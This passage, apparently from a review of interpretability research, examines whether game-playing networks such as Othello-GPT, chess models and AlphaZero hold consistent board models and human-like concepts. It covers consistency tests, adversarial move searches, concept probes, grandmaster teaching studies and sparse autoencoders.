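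The compression test takes two lists of moves that lead to the same board. The researchers sample 30 continuations from the network after the first list, using only accepted moves, and check whether the network also accepts them after the second list. Compression precision for that pair is 1 if the network accepts all of them and 0 if it rejects any. The reported score is an average over many boards. In the example at the start of this section, a network that gave C4 a probability of 30 per cent after one order and 0.5 per cent after the other would score 0 if the sample included C4.

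The distinction test takes two lists that lead to different boards. Let *T* be the set of true differences, meaning the shortest continuations that are legal after the first list but not the second. Let *N* be the corresponding set for the network, the shortest continuations that it accepts after the first list but not the second. Then:

distinction recall = the share of *T* that the network accepts after the first list and rejects after the second

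distinction precision = the share of *N* that is legal after the first list and illegal after the second

For example, compare the openings C5 and F4. White can answer C5 with C4, C6 or E6, and F4 with D3, F3 or F5, so *T* contains C4, C6 and E6. Suppose a network accepts only C4 and C3 after C5, and accepts neither after F4. Its recall is 1/3 because it has found one of the three true differences. Its precision is 1/2 because C4 is a true difference but C3, which is illegal after C5, is not.

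A network has to pass both tests. Because the Connect-4 program's predictions never change, it scores a perfect 1 on compression but 0 on distinction recall. Compression also doesn't penalise a network for accepting illegal moves, as long as it accepts the same ones after both lists.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues ran 1,000 samples of each test on Li and colleagues' networks. The table also includes two of their Manhattan networks.

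| Network | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Othello, championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Manhattan, shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

For the network trained on random games, the order of moves hardly matters. If its early layers use rules that depend on the order, the later layers correct nearly all of the errors this causes before they affect the predictions. The network trained on championship games fails on almost every pair and misses about three quarters of the true differences between boards.

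In Li and colleagues' earlier tests, the championship network made more illegal top moves and had higher probe errors than the other network. Vafa and colleagues therefore overstate the similarity when they write that existing tests show the two performing similarly. Still, neither difference was large enough for anyone to expect scores as far apart as 0.00 and 0.98.

The score of 0.00 probably exaggerates the failure because of the 1 per cent cut-off. The network trained on random games usually gives legal moves far more than 1 per cent and illegal ones far less, so the cut-off separates them. A network trained on championship games predicts what strong players choose, so it should give many legal but poor moves a very low probability, and some of these will be close to 1 per cent. Two random games seldom share a board after the opening, so each sampled continuation runs for most of a game.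 Thirty continuations contain well over a thousand moves, and the score is 0 if even one move falls from 1.1 to 0.9 per cent.

Treating the two orders differently might also help a network predict human moves, since the order gives information about the players. Karvonen's chess network, for instance, estimates how strong the players are. And the test boards come from random games, which look nothing like championship play. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* objects to the cut-off in general, calling it an ad hoc parameter.

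### Replacing moves with other legal ones

The second experiment avoids the cut-off. Vafa and colleagues let each network play out games, but at every turn they had a fixed chance of replacing its move with another legal one. In the "random" rows the replacement was a random legal move, and in the "least likely" rows it was the legal move the network gave the lowest probability. The figures are the percentages of games in which the network never chose an illegal move.

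| Network and kind of replacement | 0% replaced | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games, random | 100 | 66 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Championship games, least likely | 100 | 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Random games, random | 100 | 99 | 97 | 97 | 99 |
| Random games, least likely | 100 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 97 |

A replacement rate of 1 per cent is mild, leaving more than half of all 60-move games untouched (0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.55). Since 34 per cent of the championship network's games failed, roughly three quarters of the games with any replacement must have ended in an illegal move, and one unexpected move was usually enough to cause this. The perfect score with no replacements is misleading, because a network whose top move is illegal 5 per cent of the time in other people's games can complete a legal game of its own only by staying on lines it knows well.

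Compared with the compression score, this is much better evidence that the championship network lacks a reliable model of the board. Here the network only has to find one legal move at each turn, and doesn't have to rate poor moves correctly.

The cause of the difference is less clear. In random games any legal move may come next, so a network can reduce its training loss only by working out exactly which moves are legal. In championship games it can reduce its loss by predicting which moves good players prefer, which it can often do from familiar sequences. But the random set was also far larger, which could also explain the difference. The Manhattan results have a similar problem, since there were about 31 times as many random walks as shortest paths.

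A result from another Manhattan network suggests that the amount of training data isn't the whole explanation. Vafa and colleagues trained this network on 31 million routes that were shortest paths under slightly altered street lengths. This set was more than ten times as large as the set of true shortest paths, but the network's compression precision was 0.05, no better than the 0.10 of the network trained on the smaller set.

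### Searching for illegal moves in chess

Compression and distinction scores are averages over randomly chosen boards, so a network may score well yet fail on particular games. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* therefore searched for failures in 24 chess networks. On test games, the top move from the networks trained on the largest datasets was legal between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time.

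An adversary plays White and the network plays Black, starting from the first ten moves of a training game. The adversary makes only legal moves and wins if the network's top choice is ever illegal. The strongest adversary plays the move after which the network gives the highest probability to any single illegal reply. Weaker ones play at random or choose the move to which the network gives the lowest probability, as in the Othello experiment.

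The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each adversary succeeded, for two networks trained in the usual way to predict the next part of a move. In the last two rows, the games start with random legal moves instead of an opening from the training games.

| Training games and start of the game | Random moves | Least likely moves | Search for illegal replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million random games | 67.3 | 51.6 | 97.2 |
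| 16 million human games | 10.7 | about 7 | about 39 |
| The same, after 20 random moves | 24.4 | 16.5 | 66.7 |
| The same, after 60 random moves | 49.5 | 37.4 | 86.4 |

None of the 24 networks avoided illegal moves entirely. More important for the Othello results, choosing the least likely move was about as effective as playing at random, and both were far less effective than the search. The Othello network trained on random games has therefore passed only a weak version of this test, and a stronger adversary might well find games in which it fails.

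The chess results also reverse the ranking of the training data, with the network trained on human games much harder to mislead. The researchers argue that this robustness is partly an illusion, because the network gives most of its probability to a few strong moves, which keeps the game close to positions it knows. The rows with random openings support this argument, since the adversaries do better the further the game starts from ordinary play. But even after 60 random moves, the network trained on human games is slightly harder to mislead than the one trained on random games is from a familiar opening.

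In this pair the two training sets are of similar size, and the advantage of random games disappears. More data helped with both kinds of game. Against networks trained on random games, a randomly moving opponent succeeded in 95.4 per cent of games after 500,000 training games and in 67.3 per cent after 10 million. So much of the contrast in Othello may come from the small number of championship games. The Manhattan comparison is evidence against this, and no study has trained Othello networks on equal numbers of random and expert games and compared them on these tests.

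Many of the networks also suddenly became very unreliable past 150 moves, especially those trained to spread their probability over all the legal moves. No training game was longer than that. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* takes this as a sign that the networks don't use a board representation that is independent of the length of the game. A simpler possible explanation is that networks of this design (GPT-2) learn a separate vector for each place in the sequence, and the vectors for places beyond the longest training game are never trained. A network could then have a good board representation that breaks down in longer games because part of its input is untrained.

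### What happens after an illegal move

Cao and colleagues approach the rules from the other side and ask whether an illegal move in a game leaves a trace in Othello-GPT's activations. Their measure that needs no labelled examples starts from the distance that the activations travel between one move and the next:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖

where *z*ₜ is the residual stream after layer 5 at move *t*. They compare each distance with the average for the same move number in 2,000 legal games. They then compare the four moves that begin with the suspect one with the four moves before it. The score is high if the distances become unusually short from the suspect move onwards.

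The measure ranks an illegal move above a legal one about 68 per cent of the time (an AUROC of 0.68). It works better for moves to empty squares that flank nothing (0.76) than for moves to occupied squares (0.60). The researchers also applied the measure to features from eight kinds of sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations, and the best kind raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75.

The scores of legal and illegal moves overlap heavily, and the measure requires the three moves after the suspect one, so it could not be used to stop an illegal move as it happened. At most, the finding shows that Othello-GPT processes a game somewhat differently after an illegal move.

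The probability that the network gives to illegal moves bears more directly on consistency. Cao and colleagues found that it grows to 7.1 per cent by move 58. The network trained on random games can therefore score 0.98 on compression and still follow the rules less closely near the end of a game. A single illegal move might receive several per cent of the probability and count as accepted, but the compression test would not detect the error if the network accepted the move after both move orders.

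### When "world model" and "understanding" are justified

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello work in his newsletter *The Batch* to support the conclusion that "LLMs build world models", and so understand the world to some extent. He also acknowledged that there is no agreed scientific test of understanding. In *Map Users and Mapmakers*, Wu (2026) asks how much of Ng's conclusion the evidence supports.

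Wu accepts that the edits show Othello-GPT has a board representation and uses it to predict moves, but disputes what else follows. Two systems with the same correct map and the same method for finding routes would give identical answers to every question about that map. But if both were then given a full set of observations of a new place, one might draw a new map while the other kept using the old one. Questions about the first map couldn't reveal this difference, so skill in using one representation doesn't establish the ability to acquire another. Training produced a board representation in Othello-GPT, but that doesn't show that the finished network could work out the rules of a different game from examples.

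Ng did not claim that it could, as Wu points out. The argument is a warning about what readers may read into the word "understanding". Wu agrees that a scientist may infer a general ability as the best explanation of many successes, without ruling out every alternative. But such an inference needs evidence about learning, which more tests on ordinary Othello cannot supply. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper by Vafa and others, moves in this direction by examining what a model carries over to a new task.

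In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) defends a weaker sense of "understanding". On this account, a system understands some property of its subject if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable conventions connect that model to the subject, and the system uses the model to make reliable predictions. In Othello, the conventions include which word stands for which square. Understanding comes in degrees, and pure memorisation doesn't count. Freeborn concludes from the legal moves, probes and edits that Othello-GPT meets these conditions.

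The championship network shows why the third condition needs a demanding test. Its own games are legal and a probe can read much of the board from its activations, but its predictions usually fail after one unexpected move. On Freeborn's account, it would have much less understanding than the network trained on random games, although both have the same architecture and learned to predict the next move.

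Freeborn also proposes a "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", which holds that neural networks often capture real regularities, but tend to do so with a patchwork of locally reliable parts instead of a few general principles, and in variables that people would not choose. Using "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white" is a mild example. The local rules in Othello-GPT's early layers would be a stronger one, if they turn out to be typical. The hypothesis also explains why such a network might do well on random boards but fail against an adversary that looks for cases the patchwork handles badly.

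"World model" is easier to define than "understanding", but some definitions are stricter than others. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, call a model faithful only if its representation preserves the whole state and its prediction of the next representation matches the encoding of the real next state. In a simulated cart-and-pole system, they added noise to a correct model's predictions of the next state and found that probes still read the state perfectly, so probing can miss a failure of the second condition. Their definition doesn't fit Othello-GPT well, because the network recomputes the board from the list of moves at each turn and need not predict the next board from the current one.

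For Othello-GPT, passing the compression and distinction tests is a reasonable minimum standard for a consistent board model. If a network allowed different continuations from the same board, its predictions would depend on something other than the board, even if a probe could read the board accurately. Successful edits show that the board representation affects the next move, but the predictions could still depend on something else as well. Requiring a network to withstand every adversary would be too strict, because a person who knows the rules of chess may also lose track of a long game heard only as a list of moves. Judged by the compression and distinction tests, the network trained on random games has a good but imperfect model of Othello, and the one trained on championship games does not.

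Ng's conclusion was about language models, though, and because people write with a purpose, the text those models train on resembles championship games more than random ones. Vafa and colleagues tested eight language models on puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle when the clues fixed the seating completely. But its distinction recall was 0.56 and its compression precision only 0.21, which means it often judged the same new clue differently after two sets of clues that left the same seatings possible. All eight models are now old, and the test relied on their written answers because their probabilities weren't available. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a language model needs its own consistency test, whatever Othello-GPT has learned.

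## Finding players' concepts in AlphaZero

Unlike Othello-GPT, which has to infer where the discs are, AlphaZero's network receives the position of every piece as input. It has to learn which features of the position matter. Chess players have names for many such features, including mobility, king safety and passed pawns (pawns that no enemy pawn can stop from reaching the far end of the board). McGrath and colleagues tested whether the network, which learned only from its own games, represents these concepts.

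### Turning concepts into numbers

A probe needs a correct answer for every position, so a program must be able to compute each concept. McGrath and colleagues took 93 concepts from Stockfish 8, an engine whose hand-written evaluation adds up separate scores for things like mobility, threats and king safety. Most of these have versions for White, for Black and for the difference between them, as well as for different phases of the game. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including whether a knight attacks two pieces of higher value at once and how many pawns have no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file.

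They took positions from 100,000 human games, removed duplicates, and trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions. For yes-or-no concepts they used equal numbers of each answer. For a numerical concept *c*, the probe predicts **w** · **z** + *b* from a layer's 16,384 activations **z**, and training minimises

(1/*N*) Σₙ (**w** · **z**ₙ + *b* − *c*ₙ)² + *λ*‖**w**‖₁ + *λ*|*b*|

The first term is the average squared error. The second adds up the sizes of all the weights, which pushes most of them to zero, so the probe has to rely on a small part of the layer. For a yes-or-no concept, a function also turns the prediction into a probability.

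McGrath and colleagues scored numerical concepts by *r*², the share of the variation the probe explains on 30,000 new positions. For yes-or-no concepts they used twice the accuracy minus one, so a probe that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 0.8 and one that guesses scores 0. Besides the baseline on the raw input, they trained a probe to predict random numbers, which shows how well a probe does when there is no concept to find.

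They repeated this at every layer and at many points in training, from random weights to one million training steps, and plotted each concept's scores by layer and training step. They call these "what-when-where" plots because each shows what the network represents, when in training it appears and in which layers. The test positions stay the same, so any change in the score must come from the network.

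### What the probes could read

The table describes the results for six concepts.

| Concept | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Total score | Stockfish's overall evaluation | *r*² above 0.75 after layer 10, from 64,000 steps onwards |
| Mate threat | whether the opponent could mate at once if it were their turn | high, and rises throughout the network |
| Queen capture | whether the opponent could take the queen | high, and rises over the early layers |
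| Threats | Stockfish's combined score for attacks on pieces | fairly low, peaks early and then falls |
| Imbalance | Stockfish's score for combinations of pieces, such as two bishops | peaks early and then falls |
| Pawns on the bishop's colour | how many of a side's pawns stand on squares its only bishop can use | low even at its best |

The probe predicted the total score very badly until about 16,000 training steps, then improved quickly and levelled off at about 128,000. For many other concepts, predictions began to improve at around 32,000 steps. A second training run from different random weights produced very similar plots, so the pattern doesn't depend on one particular set of starting weights.

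The mate-threat result suggests that the network takes the opponent's possible moves into account, and McGrath and colleagues conclude that it looks at least one move ahead. This look-ahead is modest, because a network could recognise many mate threats from the pieces around the king without representing the position after the move. The work on Leela tests for much longer sequences.

When a score peaks early and then falls, the network may have used the concept as an intermediate result and discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A researcher who examined only the last layer would underestimate what the network had computed.

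A few concepts had scores near zero at every layer, and many of the poorly predicted ones concerned pawns. The probe may be at fault. There are usually more pawns than any other kind of piece, so a pawn concept may depend on many activations, which the penalty on weights discourages the probe from using. The penalty also complicates the comparison with the input. Material difference, for example, is a weighted count of pieces, with 1 point for a pawn, 3 for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. An unrestricted linear probe could compute it exactly from the input, but McGrath and colleagues' probe could predict it only after the network had trained. Training had gathered this simple count into few enough activations for a sparse probe to use.

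Some of the probe's errors reflect a real difference between AlphaZero and Stockfish. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's prediction of the total score was furthest from Stockfish's. In all 12 of these where the probe rated White's position more highly than Stockfish did, White could take Black's queen. Many of the positions were halfway through an exchange of queens. Stockfish's evaluation doesn't have to account for this because its search continues until the exchange is over, but AlphaZero's search may stop partway through, so its network has to evaluate the position.

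### Piece values

The probes don't show how the concepts relate to AlphaZero's evaluation of a position. To study this, McGrath and colleagues left out the activations and tried to predict the network's value output directly from the concepts:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₅*d*₅ + *b*)

Here *d*₁ to *d*₅ are the differences between the two sides in pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, and tanh keeps the prediction between −1 (certain loss) and 1 (certain win). The fitted weights show how much each kind of piece counts towards the evaluation. They start out meaningless and approach the values players commonly use by about 128,000 training steps.

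McGrath and colleagues then replaced the piece counts with six of Stockfish's broader scores. Material began to predict the value output at about 16,000 training steps, while king safety, threats and mobility began to do so at 32,000 or later. Space, which measures how many safe squares a side controls near the centre, became predictive late and had a low weight. Imbalance hardly contributed.

AlphaZero reached the usual piece values without being told them, but this is only limited evidence that it has human-like concepts. An extra queen usually wins the game, so any accurate prediction of the result should give a queen a large weight, however the network computes it. The order in which the broader concepts appear during training is more informative, since it shows that the evaluation depended mostly on material before it reflected subtler features.

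### Openings and Kramnik's assessment

AlphaZero's play changed in the same period. Between about 25,000 and 60,000 steps, the policy went from rating all opening moves about equally to preferring the standard ones. For example, after White moves the king's pawn to e4, four of Black's 20 legal replies (pawn to c5, c6, e5 or e6) together had 20 per cent of the probability at first, as in an even spread, but soon had 80 per cent. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had to learn roughly what pieces are worth before a good opening gave a measurable advantage. They note that the timing also depends on the training settings, such as how often the newest network replaces the one that generates games.

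Human players moved in the other direction. McGrath and colleagues measured the variety of first moves by their entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of each move. AlphaZero began at 4.32 bits, an even choice among 20 moves, and ended between 2.76 and 3.02 bits in three training runs, equivalent to an even choice among seven or eight. In recorded human games the figure rose from 0.33 bits before 1800, when nearly everyone opened with the pawn to e4, to 1.87 at the end of the twentieth century.

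The training runs did not always settle on the same openings. In one position of the Ruy Lopez, two of four runs gave about 90 per cent of the probability to the Berlin Defence, and the other two gave almost as much to the older reply of pawn to a6. Human experts long considered the Berlin slightly worse for Black, until Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, made it popular.

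Before he saw the other results, Kramnik studied samples of 100 games between successive versions of AlphaZero and described how they differed:

| Versions (training steps) | Main difference according to Kramnik |
|---|---|
| 16,000 and 32,000 | the later version has a solid grasp of what pieces are worth |
| 32,000 and 64,000 | the later version judges king safety and attacks better |
| 64,000 and 128,000 | the later version knows much better which attacks will succeed |

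This broadly agrees with the regression, in which material also came before king safety. It is one expert's opinion, but he formed it independently of the measurements.

Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short forcing sequences) before positional play, which depends on slower plans. This is plausible because the policy spreads its probability over many moves early in training, so the search cannot look far along any of them. To test this, McGrath and colleagues played successive versions against each other from ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, with 1,000 games for each set. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero gained 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123.

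The first gap is small enough to be due to chance. The second is larger, but 58 per cent of the positional games ended in draws, against 34 per cent of the tactical ones. An opening that often leads to a draw gives the stronger player fewer chances to win. McGrath and colleagues call the evidence circumstantial.

### Looking without a list of concepts

All these tests start from concepts that people already had. McGrath and colleagues therefore also simplified the activations without using labels. Each layer has 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares. With a method called non-negative matrix factorisation, they approximated this table as

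**Z** ≈ **ΩF**

where **F** contains 36 patterns, or factors, shared by all positions, and **Ω** gives the strength of each factor on each square. No entry in either table may be negative, so factors can only add to one another. The researchers then drew each factor's strengths on the board and tried to recognise what it represented.

Some factors resembled possible moves. One followed diagonal moves of up to three squares in the first layer and longer ones in later layers, as expected in a convolutional network. A factor in layer 3 seemed to count how many enemy pieces could move to each square. Another seemed to mark good moves, such as capturing an undefended queen.

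These interpretations come from looking at examples, and McGrath and colleagues say the interpretations need numerical tests, ideally ones that change the input. Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. The method also assumes that a square's activations describe that square and its surroundings, which the network's design encourages but doesn't guarantee.

### Stand-ins and entangled concepts

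The probes could also have detected something that usually occurs with a concept instead of the concept itself. For instance, a probe for king safety might be detecting how many enemy pieces stand near the king. Testing on new human games would not reveal this, because the two would be correlated there as well. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

Intervening on a concept is harder in chess than in Othello. Changing one Othello disc gives a well-defined new board, but chess concepts overlap. Suppose a queen shields its king from an attack and the opponent can capture the queen. Moving the queen out of danger would put the king in check, so researchers cannot change "the queen can be captured" on the board without also changing "the king is in check". They could edit the activations instead, but the result might be a combination that no real position produces.

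An intermediate score is also hard to interpret. Stockfish's threats concept combines the threats on the board with an estimate of how serious each one is. If a probe predicts this concept poorly, the network may not represent the threats, or it may represent them but weigh them differently from Stockfish. The good scores for queen captures and mate threats favour the second explanation, but no value of *r*² marks the point at which a concept is definitely present.

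### Testing concepts through play in Hex

Researchers can test whether a program can use a concept by giving it positions where it needs the concept to win. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (Lovering, Forde and colleagues, 2022) combined such tests with probes in the game of Hex. Two players take turns filling cells on a board of hexagons, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. Pieces never move or leave the board, and one player always wins.

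Hex players know many useful patterns. The simplest is the bridge, two pieces of the same colour with two empty cells between them, either of which would connect them. If the opponent fills one cell, the player fills the other, so the pieces are effectively connected. Lovering and colleagues tested nine patterns on an AlphaZero-style program that Jones had trained to play on a nine-by-nine board for a 2021 study. They examined it at 21 points in its training.

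For the probes, they generated 2,500 boards for each concept and compared boards containing the pattern with boards where its pieces had been moved to random cells. As a baseline, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same way and trained another probe on the network's activations for the rearranged boards. These boards contain the same information, but cells that were neighbours are now separated. The difference in accuracy between the two probes measures how much better the network represents real Hex patterns than arbitrary arrangements of pieces.

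To test the program's play, the researchers generated 100 boards for each concept. In the bridge test, both players have almost completed a chain. The opponent attacks the bridge by filling one of its two cells, and the program wins if it fills the other and loses if it doesn't. By the end of training, the program could use all the patterns that help a player connect pieces.

The program did less well with dead cells, which cannot affect the result whichever player fills them. It still played in such cells in about a quarter of the tests, and the probes also detected these concepts less accurately. A wasted move does no harm when the result is already certain, so training did little to discourage such moves. A strong engine may therefore ignore distinctions that people trying to learn from it consider important.

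Probes detected the same pattern best in the final layers when it was already connected to the edges, so that using it would win at once, and in the middle layers when it was only useful for later play. Lovering and colleagues suggest that a pattern that wins at once may need to be near the output because it directly determines the next move. They also suggest that it may take more layers to compute because it depends on connections across the whole board. They think McGrath and colleagues' chess plots show a similar division, with check represented later in the network than material.

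### Whether search or the network comes first

AlphaZero's tree search could use the concepts before the network represented them. The program began to do better on the tests about halfway through training, and the search passed them before the policy network could do so alone. Test results also improved before the probes' accuracy did. The network could instead have learned the patterns first, while predicting who would win.

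Lovering and colleagues conclude that the search discovers a concept and the network later absorbs it. This fits AlphaZero's training, in which the policy learns to imitate the search's choices. But "discovers" may be too strong, because the win in each test is only a few moves away, and a search can find the right reply by trying it out, without recognising a bridge. The results show more clearly that the search finds correct moves first and the network later learns a representation that helps it find them directly.

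The network's design gave it no information about which cells are neighbours, so Lovering and colleagues compared the first-layer weights for different cells. The weights for neighbouring cells began to grow similar at about the same time as the other concepts improved, and after the program's play in the tests had started to improve. The network therefore did not have to learn the layout of the board first.

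Tests of play partly answer the objection to probes by showing that the program can act on a concept, but they don't show that it uses the representation the probe reads. Lovering and colleagues made no interventions to link that representation to the program's play. They also acknowledge that a program might pass all the tests for patterns that help it connect by following one general rule, which is to block a chain that is about to win.

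### Extracting a concept from better and worse lines

A search limited to a list of human concepts cannot find new ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for new concepts in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to grandmasters. They started with positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final version and an earlier one rated 75 Elo points lower preferred different moves, because the final version's choices there should depend on something it learned late in training.

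For each position, they took the line of play that the search preferred and compared it with worse lines that it had also considered. They assumed that a concept explains the preference, and that it corresponds to a direction in the activations that is stronger along the better line. To find the direction, they solved

minimise ‖**v**‖₁ subject to **v** · **z**⁺ₜ ≥ **v** · **z**⁻ₜ at every step *t*

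where **z**⁺ₜ and **z**⁻ₜ are the activations *t* moves into the better and worse lines. Minimising the sum of the sizes of the entries keeps the vector simple. Written this way, a vector of zeros would satisfy every condition, so in practice the search for **v** needs an extra requirement, such as a minimum gap between the lines. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Later researchers combined this kind of comparison with sparse autoencoders.

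Schut and colleagues first tested the method on concepts people had already labelled. In the last layer before the network splits into its policy and value outputs, the inequality held for 92 per cent of new cases involving strategic themes and 76 per cent involving Stockfish's concepts, where chance would give about 50 per cent.

Schut and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect play. When they added the vector for a strategic theme to the activations, the policy solved more puzzles on that theme. Vectors that had done better in the first check also gave larger improvements. McGrath's and Lovering's studies did not include this intervention. However, Schut and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors of the same size, and they made these edits only with known themes, so the result supports the method more than it supports any of the new concepts.

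### Filtering for concepts that are teachable and new

Most of the vectors Schut and colleagues found could be trivial or apply to only one position, so they required that another network could learn the concept. For each vector, they collected positions that showed the concept strongly and looked for a "student", an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. Requiring such a student eliminated 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

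They trained the student to imitate AlphaZero's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained another student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The student trained on the concept improved more on new examples of it. It improved on random positions too, though by less, so the training also taught it some general chess.

The remaining vectors also had to be new to people. Schut and colleagues recorded the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games, and counted the independent directions in each set. The inputs were about equally varied (728 directions for AlphaZero's games and 730 for human games), but in the last shared layer AlphaZero's games produced 8,269 directions and human games 7,857. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the main directions in each set,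 and kept it only if the directions from AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error no matter how many directions were used. This eliminated 27.1 per cent of the remaining vectors.

This is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people. The vectors came from AlphaZero's games, so one would expect them to fit activations from those games better. A grandmaster might also know an idea that rarely appears in recorded games. The reactions of strong players, who described some of the moves as new or unnatural, are better evidence.

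### Four grandmasters

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and had two hours to find the best moves. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles. Finally, they had two hours to solve an equal number of new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the player's written reasoning was not wrong.

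Schut and colleagues give the results as percentages without naming the players. Converted back into numbers of puzzles, they are:

| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 |

All four players improved, and their combined score rose from 25 to 46 per cent. But nearly half the gain came from the first player, and the fourth solved only one more puzzle than before. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

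The study also describes no control group that solved both sets of puzzles without studying AlphaZero's lines in between, or that studied lines for unrelated concepts. The second set might have been easier, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied. The players might also have learned a general lesson about how AlphaZero plays, such as to consider quiet moves that break the usual rules, rather than the particular concepts. The researchers guarded against this with the student network by training another student on random positions, but they had no similar comparison for the grandmasters.

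One example shows how hard it is to say what a player learned. AlphaZero moved a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn into attacking it, then retreated to e3. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the black king's position, which in one line of play let White give up the queen for two lesser pieces. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that players already provoke pawns this way, and suggest that the queen sacrifice that follows is the new element. The grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles for this concept and two of four in the second set. The researchers describe the concept as combining improving one's own pieces, restricting the opponent's and exploiting weaknesses, which is broad enough to fit many good moves.

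They also tried to explain the new concepts by linking them to known ones that tend to occur in the same positions. For the concept in this example, the strongest links were to space and recapturing pieces. But the full network contained 29 per cent of all possible links, so a link by itself is weak evidence of what a concept means.

Agreement with AlphaZero is also an imperfect measure of good play. In one puzzle, AlphaZero chose a pawn move that forced a draw. A grandmaster objected that other moves also kept the draw but gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes, adding that "An engine doesn't understand the concept of practical play". Someone who rejected AlphaZero's move for this reason would lose a point despite understanding the position.

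The results are consistent with grandmasters learning something from AlphaZero's lines. To show that they learned the specific concepts in the vectors, a study would need more players, puzzles assigned at random to the two tests, and a comparison group that studied equally good lines chosen without the vectors.

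## Extracting features without labels

Most probes need someone to choose and label a concept first. Schut and colleagues avoided this by comparing lines of play, but they still had to choose which positions to compare. A sparse autoencoder learns its own list of features and needs only a large collection of activations.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 512 numbers can't give each of thousands of features its own direction at right angles to the rest, but the directions can overlap a little without much confusion if only a few features are active at once. Researchers call this superposition. It would explain why a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

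Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on a chess network and as many on Othello-GPT. Each learned 4,096 or 8,192 features from activations of 512 numbers. An encoder turns the activations **x** into a list of feature activations **f**, and a decoder turns that list back into an approximation **x̂**:

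**f** = ReLU(*W*ₑ(**x** − **b**_d) + **b**ₑ)

**x̂** = *W*_d **f** + **b**_d

Each row of *W*ₑ works like a linear probe, and the ReLU leaves most features off. Each column of *W*_d is one feature's direction, with length one, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active features in proportion to their activations. The vectors **b**ₑ and **b**_d are learned constants. Training minimises

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + *λ* Σᵢ *f*ᵢ

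The first term is the reconstruction error, which Karvonen and colleagues do not square. The second term penalizes every active feature, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. If *λ* is too low, the autoencoder uses many features at once, and none of them has to be meaningful. If *λ* is too high, the autoencoder leaves out information.

The penalty also affects what the features mean. Suppose that a knight on f3 and a bishop on g4 each add a vector of length one to the activations, at right angles to each other. Two separate features can reconstruct the sum with a penalty of 2*λ*. A single feature pointing halfway between them can do so with an activation of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41*λ*. If the two pieces usually appear together, the autoencoder may therefore learn one feature for the pair, even when the network represents each piece separately.

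To name a feature, researchers look at the positions in which it is most active, guess what they have in common, and check the guess with a program. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, Karvonen's informal account of the same work, describes one feature of the chess network. A white knight stood on f3 in 98 per cent of the positions where this feature was active, and in 100 per cent of those where it was above a fifth of its maximum activation. But a black bishop also stood on g4 in 79 per cent of the positions where the feature was active, and in 98 per cent of those where it was above half its maximum. The name "knight on f3" is therefore correct but incomplete. A reader of the account suggested that the feature might belong to a particular opening.

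### An early failure in Othello

Nobody can list the features that a good autoencoder should find in a model trained on ordinary text, so researchers mostly judge the results by eye or by indirect measures, such as the average number of active features. In a board game, a program can compute many of the features in advance. Linear probes can already recover the state of the Othello board almost perfectly, so the states of individual squares are obvious features to look for first.

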